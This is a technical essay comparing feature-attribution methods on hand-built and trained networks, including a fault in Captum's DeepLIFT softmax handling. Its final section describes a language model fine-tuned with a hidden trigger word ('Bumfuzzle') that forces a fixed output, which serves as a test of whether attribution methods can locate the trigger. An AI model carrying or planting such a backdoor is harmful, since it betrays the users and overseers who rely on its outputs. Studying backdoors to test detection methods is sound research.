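"The Shattered Gradients Problem" (Balduzzi et al., 2017) reports that in a plain ReLU network, the correlation between the gradients at two different inputs halves with every layer. Roughly, this is because each unit is on for about half of all inputs, so only half of the units that are on for one input are also on for another. After ten layers, the correlation is about 1/1,000, and the gradients resemble white noise. The correlation falls much more slowly in networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers.

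These results are about networks before training, so they don't show how badly shattered the gradients of a trained network are. But a small example shows that depth can shatter a gradient without much effect on the output. The function

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$$

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying T to its own output doubles the number of straight pieces, so ten layers produce a zigzag with 1,024 pieces. Dividing this zigzag by 1,024 and adding x gives a model whose output never differs from x by more than 0.001. Its slope, however, alternates between 2 and 0.

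Near x = 0.8, input times gradient therefore returns either about 1.6 or 0, switching between them whenever x moves by about 0.001. Exact Integrated Gradients returns about 0.8 throughout. A program that approximates the integral with 50 points averages 50 slopes that are each 0 or 2, so for most inputs its error is similar to the error in estimating a coin's probability of heads from 50 tosses.

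### The Shattered Gradients test

Lee and colleagues mention discontinuous outputs among the behaviours that they test, but the output in their Shattered Gradients test is continuous. XAI-Units' *model.shattered_gradients*, the documentation page for the hand-built network, describes a single linear layer followed by an activation function, by default a ReLU. The program builds the network from weights alone, which suggests this formula:

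$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{10}x_{10})$$

XAI-Units' page for the test's data, *datagenerator.shattered_grad*, lists a "bias" setting, but this adjusts the scale of the weights and does not seem to add a constant inside the unit. The generator needs at least one positive and one negative "discontinuity ratio" to set the weights. By default, the inputs have a standard deviation of only 0.05.

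There are no expected scores for this test. It uses maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the scores when the input moves slightly. These are the results, with standard deviations over five trials (lower is better):

| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 1.896 ± 0.147 | 96.579 ± 49.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.896 ± 0.147 | 17.943 ± 8.438 |
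| DeepLIFT | 1.896 ± 0.147 | 17.510 ± 8.520 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.825 ± 0.027 | 0.999 ± 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 2.089 ± 0.364 | 4.652 ± 1.020 |
| LIME with ordinary regression | 1.972 ± 0.719 | 55.196 ± 26.218 |
| LIME with lasso regression | 2.796 ± 1.055 | 2.825 ± 0.877 |

The three gradient-based methods tie on the hand-built network, but they could not tie on ReLU(x − 100). As in the cancellation test, this is probably because the network has no constant term, so its unit never switches on or off between zero and the input. All three methods give input i a score of wᵢxᵢ if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.

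If y = ReLU(10a − 10b), a = 1 and b = 0.99, the output is 0.1 and the gradient-based scores for a and b are 10 and −9.9. If b rises to 1.01, the output and both scores are 0. The heart-attack unit's scores also drop to zero as soon as one symptom outweighs the other, so this test repeats part of the cancellation test with a different measure.

The methods would behave differently if the unit contained a constant, as in ReLU(10a − 10b − 1). When an input only just turns this unit on, the unit is active for only the last part of the path. Integrated Gradients then returns scores close to zero, which grow gradually as the input moves further past the threshold, while input times gradient still jumps. On trained networks, which normally have such constants, the maximum sensitivity of Integrated Gradients was less than a fifth of that of input times gradient.

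### What the sensitivity numbers measure

Captum's version of maximum sensitivity divides the change in the scores by the size of the original scores. If the original scores are all zero, it leaves the change undivided, which makes the results hard to interpret.

For ReLU(10a − 10b), going from b = 0.99 to b = 1.01 reduces the total size of the scores (the square root of the sum of their squares) from about 14 to zero. Dividing this change by 14 gives a sensitivity of 1. In the opposite direction, the scores start at zero, so the same jump gives a sensitivity of 14. With weights of 100 instead of 10, the first sensitivity would still be 1, but the second would be 141.

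The sensitivity of the gradient-based methods therefore depends on the scale of the weights. The XAI-Units walkthrough runs the test with other settings. There, DeepLIFT had a maximum sensitivity of 114.367, about 60 times its result in the paper, and layer-wise relevance propagation had the same result. KernelSHAP (3.910) and Shapley value sampling (1.184) changed much less.

The division could also explain the large increases on the trained networks, whose predictions had a mean squared error of only 0.003. Where the hand-built network gives scores of exactly zero, a trained network might give scores with a total size of 0.01. A jump from 0.01 to 2 would count as about 200. LIME's results fit this explanation. Its sensitivity hardly changed with lasso regression, which sets small coefficients to exactly zero, but rose from 1.972 to 55.196 with ordinary regression. This is only a guess,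 since Lee and colleagues do not analyse these increases.

For methods that sample at random, part of the measured sensitivity is noise between runs. In the same walkthrough, LIME had a sensitivity of 0.200 on a weighted sum, which has no jumps, while input times gradient had a sensitivity of 0.017.

Shapley value sampling has this problem too. In the example with a = 1, the exact Shapley values are 5.05 and −4.95 at b = 0.99 and 5 and −5 at b = 1.01, a change of about 1%. But two runs on the same input, each with 25 random orders, typically differ by about 22%. Much of the measured 0.825 may therefore come from sampling, and using more orders would reduce that part.

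The test shows that some scores are less stable than others, but not which scores are correct. In the example, a separate argument about removal order is needed to show that the two zeros at b = 1.01 are misleading.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can both always change continuously with the input and always tell users how to get a better decision.

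### An output that jumps

A model might output 1 if x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The output rises by 1 between the baseline, x = 0, and x = 1. The slope is zero everywhere except at x = 0.5, where it does not exist.

Input times gradient returns 0. Integrated Gradients also returns 0 in practice, because the slope is zero at every point the program samples. The scores should add up to 1, so completeness fails by 1, and sampling more points does not help. Feature ablation and the Shapley calculation compare only the two outputs and return 1. DeepLIFT's ratio would also give 1 if the software treated the step as a unit.

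Sundararajan and colleagues' proof that Integrated Gradients is complete assumes a function that is continuous everywhere, so the 0 that the method gives for a step does not contradict the proof. SHAP's documentation similarly describes Integrated Gradients as a method for differentiable models. Applying it to a step is a mistake that a completeness check would reveal.

This case has a clear answer, unlike the disputes about interacting inputs. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider a function that uses only one input. They prove that if the scores are complete and every input that never affects the output scores 0, the input the function uses must get the entire change, which here is 1.

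They also use a step function to show that a stricter, local requirement would conflict with completeness. Suppose an input had to score 0 whenever the output is flat around its current value. The output is flat at x = 1, so x would have to score 0, but completeness requires a score of 1. A local explanation and one relative to a baseline differ here because a slightly lower salary would not change the output for this applicant, but having no salary would.

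A correct score must jump where the output jumps. The correct score is 0 at x = 0.499 and 1 at x = 0.501. Maximum sensitivity would penalise a method for this jump, so it is a sensible test only where the output is continuous.

### A steep slope instead of a step

Replacing the step by a steep curve makes Integrated Gradients correct in theory. The sigmoid function

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1000(x - 0.5)}}$$

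is smooth and rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between about x = 0.495 and x = 0.505. The exact integral from 0 to 1 is almost exactly 1. The numerical result depends on whether a sampled point happens to fall on the steep part:

| Points on the path (middle of equal parts) | Integrated Gradients score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.002 |
| 51 | 4.90 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 101 | 2.48 |
| 300 | 0.94 |
| 301 | 1.06 |
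| 1,000 | 1.00 |

With 50 points, the two nearest to the rise are at 0.49 and 0.51, where the curve is almost flat. With 51, one point falls exactly at 0.5, where the slope is 250, so the estimate is about 250/51, or 4.9. Even 300 points, the upper end of the usual range, leave an error of 6%. A completeness check exposes this error as it does for the step, but here adding more points corrects it.

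Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that methods satisfying three common requirements give scores similar to input times gradient. The requirements are completeness, a score of 0 for unused inputs, and linearity, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores. The scores are not similar for the sigmoid at x = 1, where input times gradient gives 0 and a complete method gives 1.

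This is compatible with their theorem, which bounds the difference by an amount proportional to the model's largest second derivative. For the sigmoid, that derivative is about 96,000, so the bound barely constrains the difference. They extend the argument to ReLU networks by rounding off the kinks, but the largest second derivative grows without limit as the rounding gets finer.

### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

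LIME with a present-or-absent encoding returns 1 for the step. If LIME instead fits a line to varied raw values of x, the score depends on how far those values are from the original x.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, calculate LIME's coefficients in the limit of very many samples, which separates its design from its sampling noise. The same approach works for the step. If the values come from a normal distribution around x with standard deviation s, the slope of the best line is

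$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-(x - 0.5)^2/(2s^2)}$$

At x = 1, this gives:

| Width s | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's coefficient | 0.000 | 0.216 | 0.484 | 0.352 | 0.079 |

A narrow neighbourhood contains no values on the other side of the step, so LIME does not detect the step. A very wide neighbourhood contains values on both sides, but spreads the same rise of 1 over a long distance. The coefficient is largest when the width equals the distance to the step. No width is correct in general, because each corresponds to a different question about how far the input might move. LIME's closeness weights have the same effect as a smaller width.

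The default version for tables, which Garreau and von Luxburg analyse, divides each feature's range into four boxes with equal shares of the data. It then encodes whether a variant falls into the same box as the input, rather than using the raw value. Suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For x = 1 and a step at 0.5, the output is 1 in the input's own box and averages ⅓ in the other three, so the coefficient is ⅔.

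If the step is in the middle of the top box, at 0.875, the result is worse. Half the variants in that box have an output of 1 and all variants in the other boxes have an output of 0, so the coefficient is ½. Every input in the top box gets this score, including x = 0.8, whose output is 0. An applicant below the lender's cut-off would get the same positive score for salary as one above it. Garreau and von Luxburg warn of such misleading artefacts for decision trees and other models that divide the inputs into regions.

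### Smoothing the gradient

SmoothGrad (Smilkov et al., 2017) averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. For ReLU(x − 100) with noise of standard deviation 1, the average slope is 0.496 at x = 99.99 and 0.504 at x = 100.01. Multiplying these slopes by the input gives 49.6 and 50.4, whereas the unsmoothed gradient gives 0 and 100.01.

The jump is gone, but the scores are about 50 even though the output is at most 0.01. SmoothGrad would do much better than input times gradient on maximum sensitivity here, although its score at x = 99.99 is further from the actual contribution.

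On the step function, SmoothGrad returns 0 however many samples it uses, because every sampled gradient is 0. Averaging the outputs over the noise first and then taking the slope would give the same result as LIME's coefficient, which is 0.484 for a width of 0.5. The order of averaging and taking the slope matters at a jump, but not for continuous functions such as ReLU.

SmoothGrad scores also depend on the number of samples. With ten samples per input, the random error in the score for ReLU(x − 100) is about 16. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) notes that in practice people use only a few samples because more would take too much computation, and proposes a more efficient alternative, SmoothDiff.

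Another way is to smooth the network itself. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, 2025) traces sharp transitions to the ReLU and replaces it with a version averaged over a normal distribution. For a single unit, this gives the same slopes as SmoothGrad, but the smoothed unit is a different model. With a width of 1, it outputs 0.40 at x = 100, where the original outputs 0. The paper calls the difference between the two models' explanations the explanation gap, and warns that explanations of a substitute may not be faithful to the original.

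In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann (2026) instead splits a network into two functions that never decrease when an input increases, and observes that small changes to the input affect their gradients less than the original network's. Both functions are still piecewise linear, so their gradients can still jump. For a step function, any such split that leaves the pieces flat would give gradients of 0.

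### Counting the jumps

To explain a step, a method has to use the size of the jump. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method of the same name that does this directly, for models that combine neural networks with decision trees, which lenders sometimes use. The method integrates the slopes along the continuous parts of the path and adds the jumps, crediting each jump to the features responsible for it. For the step at 0.5, the slopes contribute 0 and the jump contributes 1, so x gets the correct score.

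When several inputs have thresholds, the path determines which one gets the credit. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a > 0.3 and b > 0.7, and 0 otherwise, and both inputs are 1. On the straight path from zero, a passes its threshold first, but the output stays at 0. The output jumps to 1 when b passes 0.7, so b gets an attribution of 1 and a gets 0, even though both must pass their thresholds for the output to be 1. Integrated Gradients also gave all the credit for min(a, b) to one input.

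Taimeskhanov and Garreau start from functions like this one. Their simplest building block is an indicator function, which is 1 inside a box and 0 outside. For two inputs between 0 and 1 and a box with widths $l_a$ and $l_b$, one of their proposed definitions is

$$\phi_a = l_b \text{ if } a \text{ is within its range, otherwise } 0, \qquad \phi_b = l_a \text{ if } b \text{ is within its range, otherwise } 0$$

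An input gets more credit if the other input's range is wide, because a wide range is easy to satisfy and explains little. The scores for a decision tree follow by adding up its boxes. For a continuous model, one covers the inputs with ever smaller boxes, and in the limit the scores become

$$\phi_a = \int_0^1 f(a, t)\,dt, \qquad \phi_b = \int_0^1 f(t, b)\,dt$$

Each score is the average output with one input fixed and the other varied over its whole range. The calculation uses no slopes, so neither a steep sigmoid nor a shattered gradient is a problem. The framework requires that two models with nearly equal outputs everywhere have nearly equal scores. The tiny zigzag therefore hardly affects the scores, although it makes input times gradient alternate between 0 and 1.6.

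The table compares the methods at a = b = 1. In the first model, b has no effect.

| Method | Step in a at 0.5 (a, b) | a > 0.3 and b > 0.7 (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, SmoothGrad times input, numerical Integrated Gradients | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Feature ablation | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley values | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Generalized Integrated Gradients | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Taimeskhanov and Garreau's definition | 1, ½ | 0.3, 0.7 |

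In the right column, the last method gives more credit to the stricter condition, which seems sensible. In the left column, it gives ½ to b, an input that doesn't affect the output, because the average output is ½ whatever the value of b. Adding 5 to every output would add 5 to both scores.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau deliberately give up completeness and the requirement that unused inputs score 0, which they consider too restrictive. Subtracting the average output would partly fix the left column, giving ½ to a and 0 to b. The scores would then compare the input with the average of all inputs instead of zero. Without this correction, someone who reads the scores as contributions would think b mattered.

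## Inputs that affect every class equally, and a fault found in a software library

A classifier usually calculates a raw score for each class, also called a logit, and then converts the raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With $y_i$ for the raw score of class i, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Suppose a model decides whether a patient has flu or a cold. Fever (a) counts towards flu, a runny nose (b) counts towards a cold, and a cough (s) counts equally towards both. The raw scores are a + s for flu and b + s for a cold, so the probability of flu is

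$$p = \frac{e^{a+s}}{e^{a+s} + e^{b+s}} = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + e^{b}}$$

The factor $e^s$ cancels. At a = 2, b = 1 and s = 5, the raw scores are 7 and 6 and the probability of flu is 0.731. Without the cough, the raw scores are 2 and 1, and the probability is still 0.731.

This works only if the input adds the same amount to every class's raw score. If the model also had a class "healthy" with a raw score fixed at 0, the cough would raise the probability of flu from 0.665 to 0.731.

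### Raw scores and probabilities

An attribution method can explain either the raw score for flu or its probability. With a zero baseline, the scores are:

| Output and method | a (fever) | b (runny nose) | s (cough) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, all methods | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Probability, input times gradient | 0.393 | −0.197 | 0 | 0.197 |
| Probability, Integrated Gradients | 0.462 | −0.231 | 0 | 0.231 |
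| Probability, feature ablation | 0.462 | −0.150 | 0 | 0.312 |
| Probability, Shapley values | 0.421 | −0.190 | 0 | 0.231 |

The cough is the most important input for the raw score because it added 5 of the 7 points. This is correct, but it would mislead a doctor who wants to know why the model chose flu over a cold.

For the probability, every method in the table gives the cough a score of 0. Input times gradient gives 0 because the cough's effects on the probability through the two raw scores are equal in size and opposite in sign. The cough never changes the probability, so it scores 0 in every removal order and against every baseline. This 0 therefore does not depend on a convention, unlike the expected scores for interacting inputs.

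Lee and colleagues built their Uncertainty test on this behaviour. Its hand-built network is a linear layer followed by a softmax. Some inputs, which they call common features, add the same amount to every class's raw score. The test checks only the mean squared attribution score of these inputs, called the mask error.

### DeepLIFT's advice

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the raw scores rather than the probabilities. Probabilities cannot rise above 1, so a complete method has little further change to distribute once the model is confident. For example, if a model applies a sigmoid, which works like a two-class softmax, to the raw score x₁ + x₂, then at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0 the output rises from 0.5 to 0.982, and DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 0.482. At x₁ = x₂ = 5, the output is almost 1, and each input gets only 0.25. x₁ now contributes 5 to the raw score instead of 4, but its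 attribution is about half as large.

Using raw scores brings back the problem with the cough. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting each input's average contribution over all classes. With $C_i$ for an input's contribution to the raw score of class i, and n classes,

$$C_i' = C_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} C_j$$

Fever contributes 2 to flu and 0 to a cold, and subtracting the average of 1 leaves 2 − 1 = 1 for flu. The runny nose contributes 0 to flu and 1 to a cold, an average of 0.5, which leaves 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for flu. The cough contributes 5 to both, which leaves 0.

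An earlier version of the method, in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), subtracts the average from the weights instead. The weights of a are 1 for flu and 0 for a cold, so they become ½ and −½, while both weights of s become 0. This gives the same scores.

The subtraction is valid because subtracting the same number from all raw scores does not change the softmax. But subtracting the contribution to one particular class would be valid for the same reason. Subtracting the contribution to a cold gives 2, −1 and 0, which explains flu compared with a cold rather than with the average class. With two classes, the results of the two subtractions differ only by a factor of 2, but with more classes the ranking of the inputs can change.

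### The fault in Captum

Captum, the library that supplied the methods for the benchmark, did the reverse of what the DeepLIFT paper recommends. Lee and colleagues found that it subtracted an average when a user explained the probabilities, but not when the user explained the raw scores. DeepLIFT had these mask errors on the hand-built networks:

| What DeepLIFT explained | Mask error |
|---|---|
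| Probabilities (Captum's default treatment) | 62.9 ± 80.5 |
| Raw scores | 0.991 ± 0.016 |
| Raw scores with the average subtracted | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

All the other methods had an error of 0.000 when they explained the probabilities.

The error of 0.991 is not a sign of faulty code. If each common input has a weight of 1 and follows a standard normal distribution, its correct contribution to a raw score is its own value, whose square averages 1.

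An error of 62.9 is much harder to explain, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. It probably comes from the way Captum extended DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to the softmax. For each class, the rule divides the change in probability by the change in that class's raw score. For flu, this ratio is 0.231/7 = 0.033. If s is −1.99 instead of 5, which can happen when the inputs are measured relative to an average, the raw score for flu is 0.01, but the probability is still 0.731. The ratio is then 0.231/0.01 = 23.1, about 700 times as large.

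Captum then subtracted an average from these ratios, but it averaged over all the patients in a batch as well as over the classes. The first patient's cough correctly gets 0 when the program explains that patient alone, but it gets −57.7 when the second patient, with s = −1.99, is in the same batch. A tester who explained one input at a time would therefore have seen the test pass.

A few inputs with raw scores close to zero can dominate the average error, which would also explain why the standard deviation over the five trials is larger than the mean.

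### Why the trained network did not reveal it

On the trained networks, DeepLIFT had a mask error of 0.002. Of the seven methods, only Shapley value sampling and LIME with lasso regression did better, both with 0.001. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.006 and KernelSHAP 0.007. Someone who compared the methods only on trained networks would have ranked the faulty DeepLIFT program among the best.

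Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the trained networks probably made little use of the common inputs. These inputs do not affect the probabilities, and therefore do not affect the labels, so a network can predict just as well without adding them to every raw score. Even a faulty rule gives a small score to an input that the network hardly uses. Another possibility is that the trained networks had no softmax layer, in which case the faulty rule would never have run. PyTorch classifiers often return raw scores and leave the softmax to the training procedure.

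### Telling a fault in the code from a fault in the method

The hand-built network lets a tester compare three scores: the expected one, the one calculated by hand from the published method, and the one the program returns. If the program's score matches the hand calculation but both differ from the expected score, the difference comes from the method or the expectation, as with DeepLIFT's zeros for the heart-attack unit. If the program's score differs from the hand calculation, the code is wrong or the user has called it incorrectly.

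Here the published procedure gives the common inputs exactly 0, but the program gave them nonzero values. Methods that sample at random need one more check, because too few samples can also make a program's results differ from the published procedure's.

Finding such a fault does not always require an exact expected score. A completeness check had already pointed to Captum's softmax rule in 2020. According to Lightrun's *Large DeepLift delta with BERT explicit softmax init*, a copy of a GitHub discussion, a user of the language model BERT had rewritten its softmax functions as separate layers so that Captum could recognise them. The gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output went from −1.9 to about −12.4 million on the same inputs. In December 2020, the participant NarineK tried a much smaller network and found that the scores added up to the change in output only if the softmax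 followed the same rule as other non-linear layers, without the subtraction.

In BERT, the subtraction was more than a problem of presentation, because BERT uses softmax functions in its attention layers and the DeepLIFT paper's advice concerns only the final layer. The user suspected that the error grew with every layer it passed through.

### Captum after the change

By June 2026, Captum had removed the subtraction from its source code. The change does not appear in the release notes for versions 0.6.0 to 0.8.0, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*. The latest version in July 2026 was 0.9.0, according to Captum's package description page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*. Anyone reproducing older DeepLIFT results should therefore check which softmax rule the installed version contains.

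Removing the subtraction makes the scores complete again, but it doesn't make the cough's score zero. The new code also has a separate procedure for a softmax that the model calls as a function instead of including as a layer. It breaks the softmax into simpler steps and applies DeepLIFT's rules to each. These are the scores for the flu patient, calculated from the code's formulas:

| DeepLIFT on the probability of flu | a (fever) | b (runny nose) | s (cough) | Sum |
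|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, one patient at a time | 0.033 | −0.017 | 0 | 0.017 |
| New rule, softmax as a layer | 0.066 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.231 |
| New rule, softmax as a function | 0 | 0.039 | 0.193 | 0.231 |
| New rule, average subtracted before the softmax | 0.462 | −0.231 | 0 | 0.231 |

The probability rises by 0.231 from the baseline, so the old rule leaves most of the change unexplained. The new rules account for all of it but attribute most of it to the cough. In the third row, the runny nose has a positive score, although it lowers the probability of flu in every removal order.

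When the softmax is a layer, Captum treats the probability of flu as if it depended only on the raw score for flu. The probability also depends on the raw score for a cold, and the cough's effect cancels only if the calculation includes both scores. The new version would therefore still fail the Uncertainty test on probabilities. This remaining error comes from the rule that Captum applies to the softmax, whereas the subtraction error came from misapplying the paper's advice. Lee and colleagues got their perfect result by following that advice in full, using raw scores and subtracting the average.

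Captum's DeepLIFT has no setting for this, but users can change the model. Subtracting the average raw score before the softmax leaves the network's probabilities unchanged and removes the cough's effect before the non-linear step. The resulting scores, shown in the last row, are the same for both ways of writing the softmax and equal the Integrated Gradients scores. If the network instead returns the raw scores minus their average, without a softmax, DeepLIFT returns 1, −0.5 and 0, as in the original paper.

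### Other faults in DeepLIFT software

According to a bug report on GitHub, version 0.6.0 of Captum introduced a fault in DeepLIFT. The version changed how DeepLIFT receives gradients from PyTorch, so that the method could handle models whose layers overwrite their inputs. One line wasn't updated to match, in the rule for max pooling (a layer that passes on the largest value in each patch of an image). The line took the first item of what it received, which was the whole gradient in the old format, a one-item list, but only the first part of the gradient in the new format. The report doesn't give the effect on any scores. The June 2026 code uses the whole gradient.

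More generally, DeepLIFT programs must distinguish non-linear layers from linear ones, and they usually do this with a list of non-linear layers. They apply DeepLIFT's rules to the layers on the list and use the ordinary slope everywhere else. If a researcher writes a non-linear layer that is not on the list, the program treats it as linear and returns wrong scores.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for a package that analyses DNA models, shows this on a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds. The tutorial compares a DNA sequence with 20 shuffled versions of it and averages the DeepLIFT scores. For the network's prediction of the total signal, tangermeme and Captum gave identical scores, which added up to the change in output almost exactly.

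The network also predicts how the signal is distributed over 1,000 positions. To get a single output, the tutorial multiplies each position's raw score by its softmax probability and adds up the results. The layer that does the multiplication was not on tangermeme's list. The sums of the attribution scores were off by 0.66 to 1.40, and the program printed a warning. Adding the layer to the list reduced the errors to about 0.0000001.

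A gap this small shows that no credit is missing, but credit could still be misplaced, as it is for the cough. This model avoids one source of misplaced credit by subtracting the average raw score before the softmax.

The completeness check can also report an error where there is none. DNA models need a correction to the scores because each position holds exactly one of four letters. Captum applied this correction before checking the sum, and reported gaps of 2.3 to 3.8 for the total signal, even though its scores matched those of tangermeme. Without the correction, the gaps were again close to zero.

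## What the tests say about trained networks

Testing an attribution method on a hand-built network shows how the method handles one behaviour in one design. But people use these methods on trained networks, which may produce the same behaviour with different weights, mix it with others, or fail to learn it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on their hand-built networks may not hold for real ones.

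Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, points out that when an attribution on a trained network looks wrong, either the method or the network may be at fault. Suppose LIME marks a bird's body as the reason a network recognised the bird. A tester blanks out the body, and the network still outputs "bird". The tester would count this against LIME, although the network may have given a confident wrong answer to an image unlike any in its training data.

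Akhavan Rahnama finds the blame problem in almost every kind of evaluation, including those with human judges, who may reject a correct explanation because the model doesn't reach its output the way they would. The exception is a test whose expected scores come from a model simple enough to read. In logistic regression, for example, a feature contributes its weight times its value to the log-odds. Hand-built networks avoid the problem in the same way. But a method that explains simple models correctly may still fail on the complex models people need it for.

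### Recalculating the expected scores

A tester can reduce the blame problem by taking the expected scores from interventions on the trained network instead of from the intended rule, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did.

Lee and colleagues do not seem to have calculated the expected scores from the trained networks, because they say the larger errors on those networks come from a mismatch between the network and the rule. Scores calculated from the networks themselves would not have this mismatch.

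The difference can be large. Suppose a network has learned the heart-attack rule imperfectly, as ReLU(0.9a − 0.7b). For a patient with both symptoms it outputs 0.2 instead of 0. Removing b first gives expected scores of 0.9 and −0.9 under the rule, but 0.9 and −0.7 on the network itself:

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Mean squared error against the rule | Mean squared error against the network |
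|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based methods | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.2125 | 0.1225 |

All of the gradient-based methods' error comes from the network. The network's mistake also makes these methods look much better than they would on ReLU(0.9a − b), where their error is 0.81. The same thing may have happened in the benchmark's cancellation test.

Recalculation needs only two extra model runs for each pair of inputs, but it doesn't determine which input to remove first. It also works only if the network gives sensible outputs when inputs are missing.

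### Shapes on textured backgrounds

XAI-Units has no hand-built networks for images. Lee and colleagues instead generated 3,000 images of shapes on textured backgrounds and trained two kinds of network to classify the shapes. One was a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The other was a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and can combine information from any of them. The test measures the share of the absolute scores that falls on the shape and a three-pixel border around it. In the balanced images, every shape appeared equally often on every background, while in the imbalanced ones the background gave a clue to the shape.

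| | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, imbalanced | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.944 | 0.522 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Input times gradient | 0.955 | 0.497 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.949 | 0.531 | 0.675 | 0.491 |
| Network's test accuracy | 0.862 | 0.925 | 0.818 | 0.958 |

With balanced backgrounds, about 95% of the attribution fell on the shape for the convolutional network, but only about 70% for the transformer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses the background more because it has no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. If so, some attribution to the background is correct, and scoring against the mask wrongly counts it as an error, because that scoring assumes the network uses only the shape. The transformer's accuracy was 82%, so it may well have been using something else.

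Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, have a stronger case for this assumption. They also place shapes on backgrounds that do not depend on the class, but they use different backgrounds for training and testing. Their networks reach about 99% accuracy, which they could not do by relying on memorised backgrounds.

Even a perfect classifier can use the background. Suppose pixel p contains a signal of 1 plus a background brightness of 3, and a neighbouring pixel q contains only the background. The model y = p − q recovers the signal exactly. With a zero baseline, every method gives p a score of 4 and q a score of −3, which puts 43% of the absolute attribution on a background pixel. These scores are correct, but they would rate poorly when compared with a mask that covers only p.

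Building image classifiers by hand avoids this assumption. In *BEAM*, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) build both convolutional networks and vision transformers this way, so they can calculate each pixel's contribution exactly. They report that attribution methods highlighted every instance of a concept even when only some instances contributed to the output. The methods also failed to show that an image belonged to a class because a feature was absent, which resembles the missing heartbeat problem.

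### What drives attributions in trained image models

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions depend on what a network has learned. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the class. In the second, half of each class had it, and in the third, none did. The researchers then gave all the networks the same test photographs, with and without the watermark.

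The networks trained on informative watermarks used them to separate cats from dogs. Their score on this task (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer depended on the class. The networks trained on uninformative watermarks stayed at about 0.89.

The attributions hardly reflected this difference. In all three groups of networks, pixels in the watermarked area scored about twice the image's average when the watermark was present. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this relative score, depending on the attribution method. Whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

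A user who sees a highlighted watermark therefore cannot conclude that the network has learned to use it as a shortcut. The scores themselves may not be wrong, however. Clark and colleagues require important features to carry information about the class, while attribution scores measure contributions to an output. A network can respond to an uninformative watermark, just as p − q responds to the background. The networks trained without watermarks became slightly worse at separating cats from dogs when some photographs had watermarks, so the watermark must have changed some outputs. Comparing each network's outputs with and without the watermark would show how much of the watermark's score is justified.

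The baseline probably explains part of the result too. The watermark brightened the photographs, which moved pixel values further from zero. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more. Integrated Gradients did the same, except on the networks trained without watermarks, where it showed no clear change. Two other methods still gave the watermark more importance, apparently because they respond to its edges.

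Clark and colleagues used one network architecture and the methods' default settings. They warn that benchmarks can overrate attribution methods if the relevant objects stand out visually, which could apply to the shapes in XAI-Units. However, when the background became informative, the share of attribution on those shapes fell from about 95% to about 50% for the convolutional networks, so these attributions depended on what the networks had learned. Running an edge filter on the same images would show how much of the 95% comes from the shapes' visibility.

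### A trigger word in a language model

For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to respond with one particular Chinese word whenever the prompt contained "Bumfuzzle". The training data included ordinary prompts paired with the original model's answers, and the same prompts with "Bumfuzzle" added, paired with the Chinese word.

They made two versions, both of which responded correctly to the trigger in every test. They optimised the response more aggressively in the second version, which reduced its accuracy on a set of maths problems to 8%, from about 50% for the original model.

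The test measures the trigger's share of the positive attribution. These are the means and standard deviations for 1,000 prompts, or 100 for Shapley value sampling, which took much longer to run:

| Method | First version | More aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 ± 0.102 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 ± 0.063 | 0.669 ± 0.066 |
| LIME | 0.018 ± 0.056 | 0.367 ± 0.113 |
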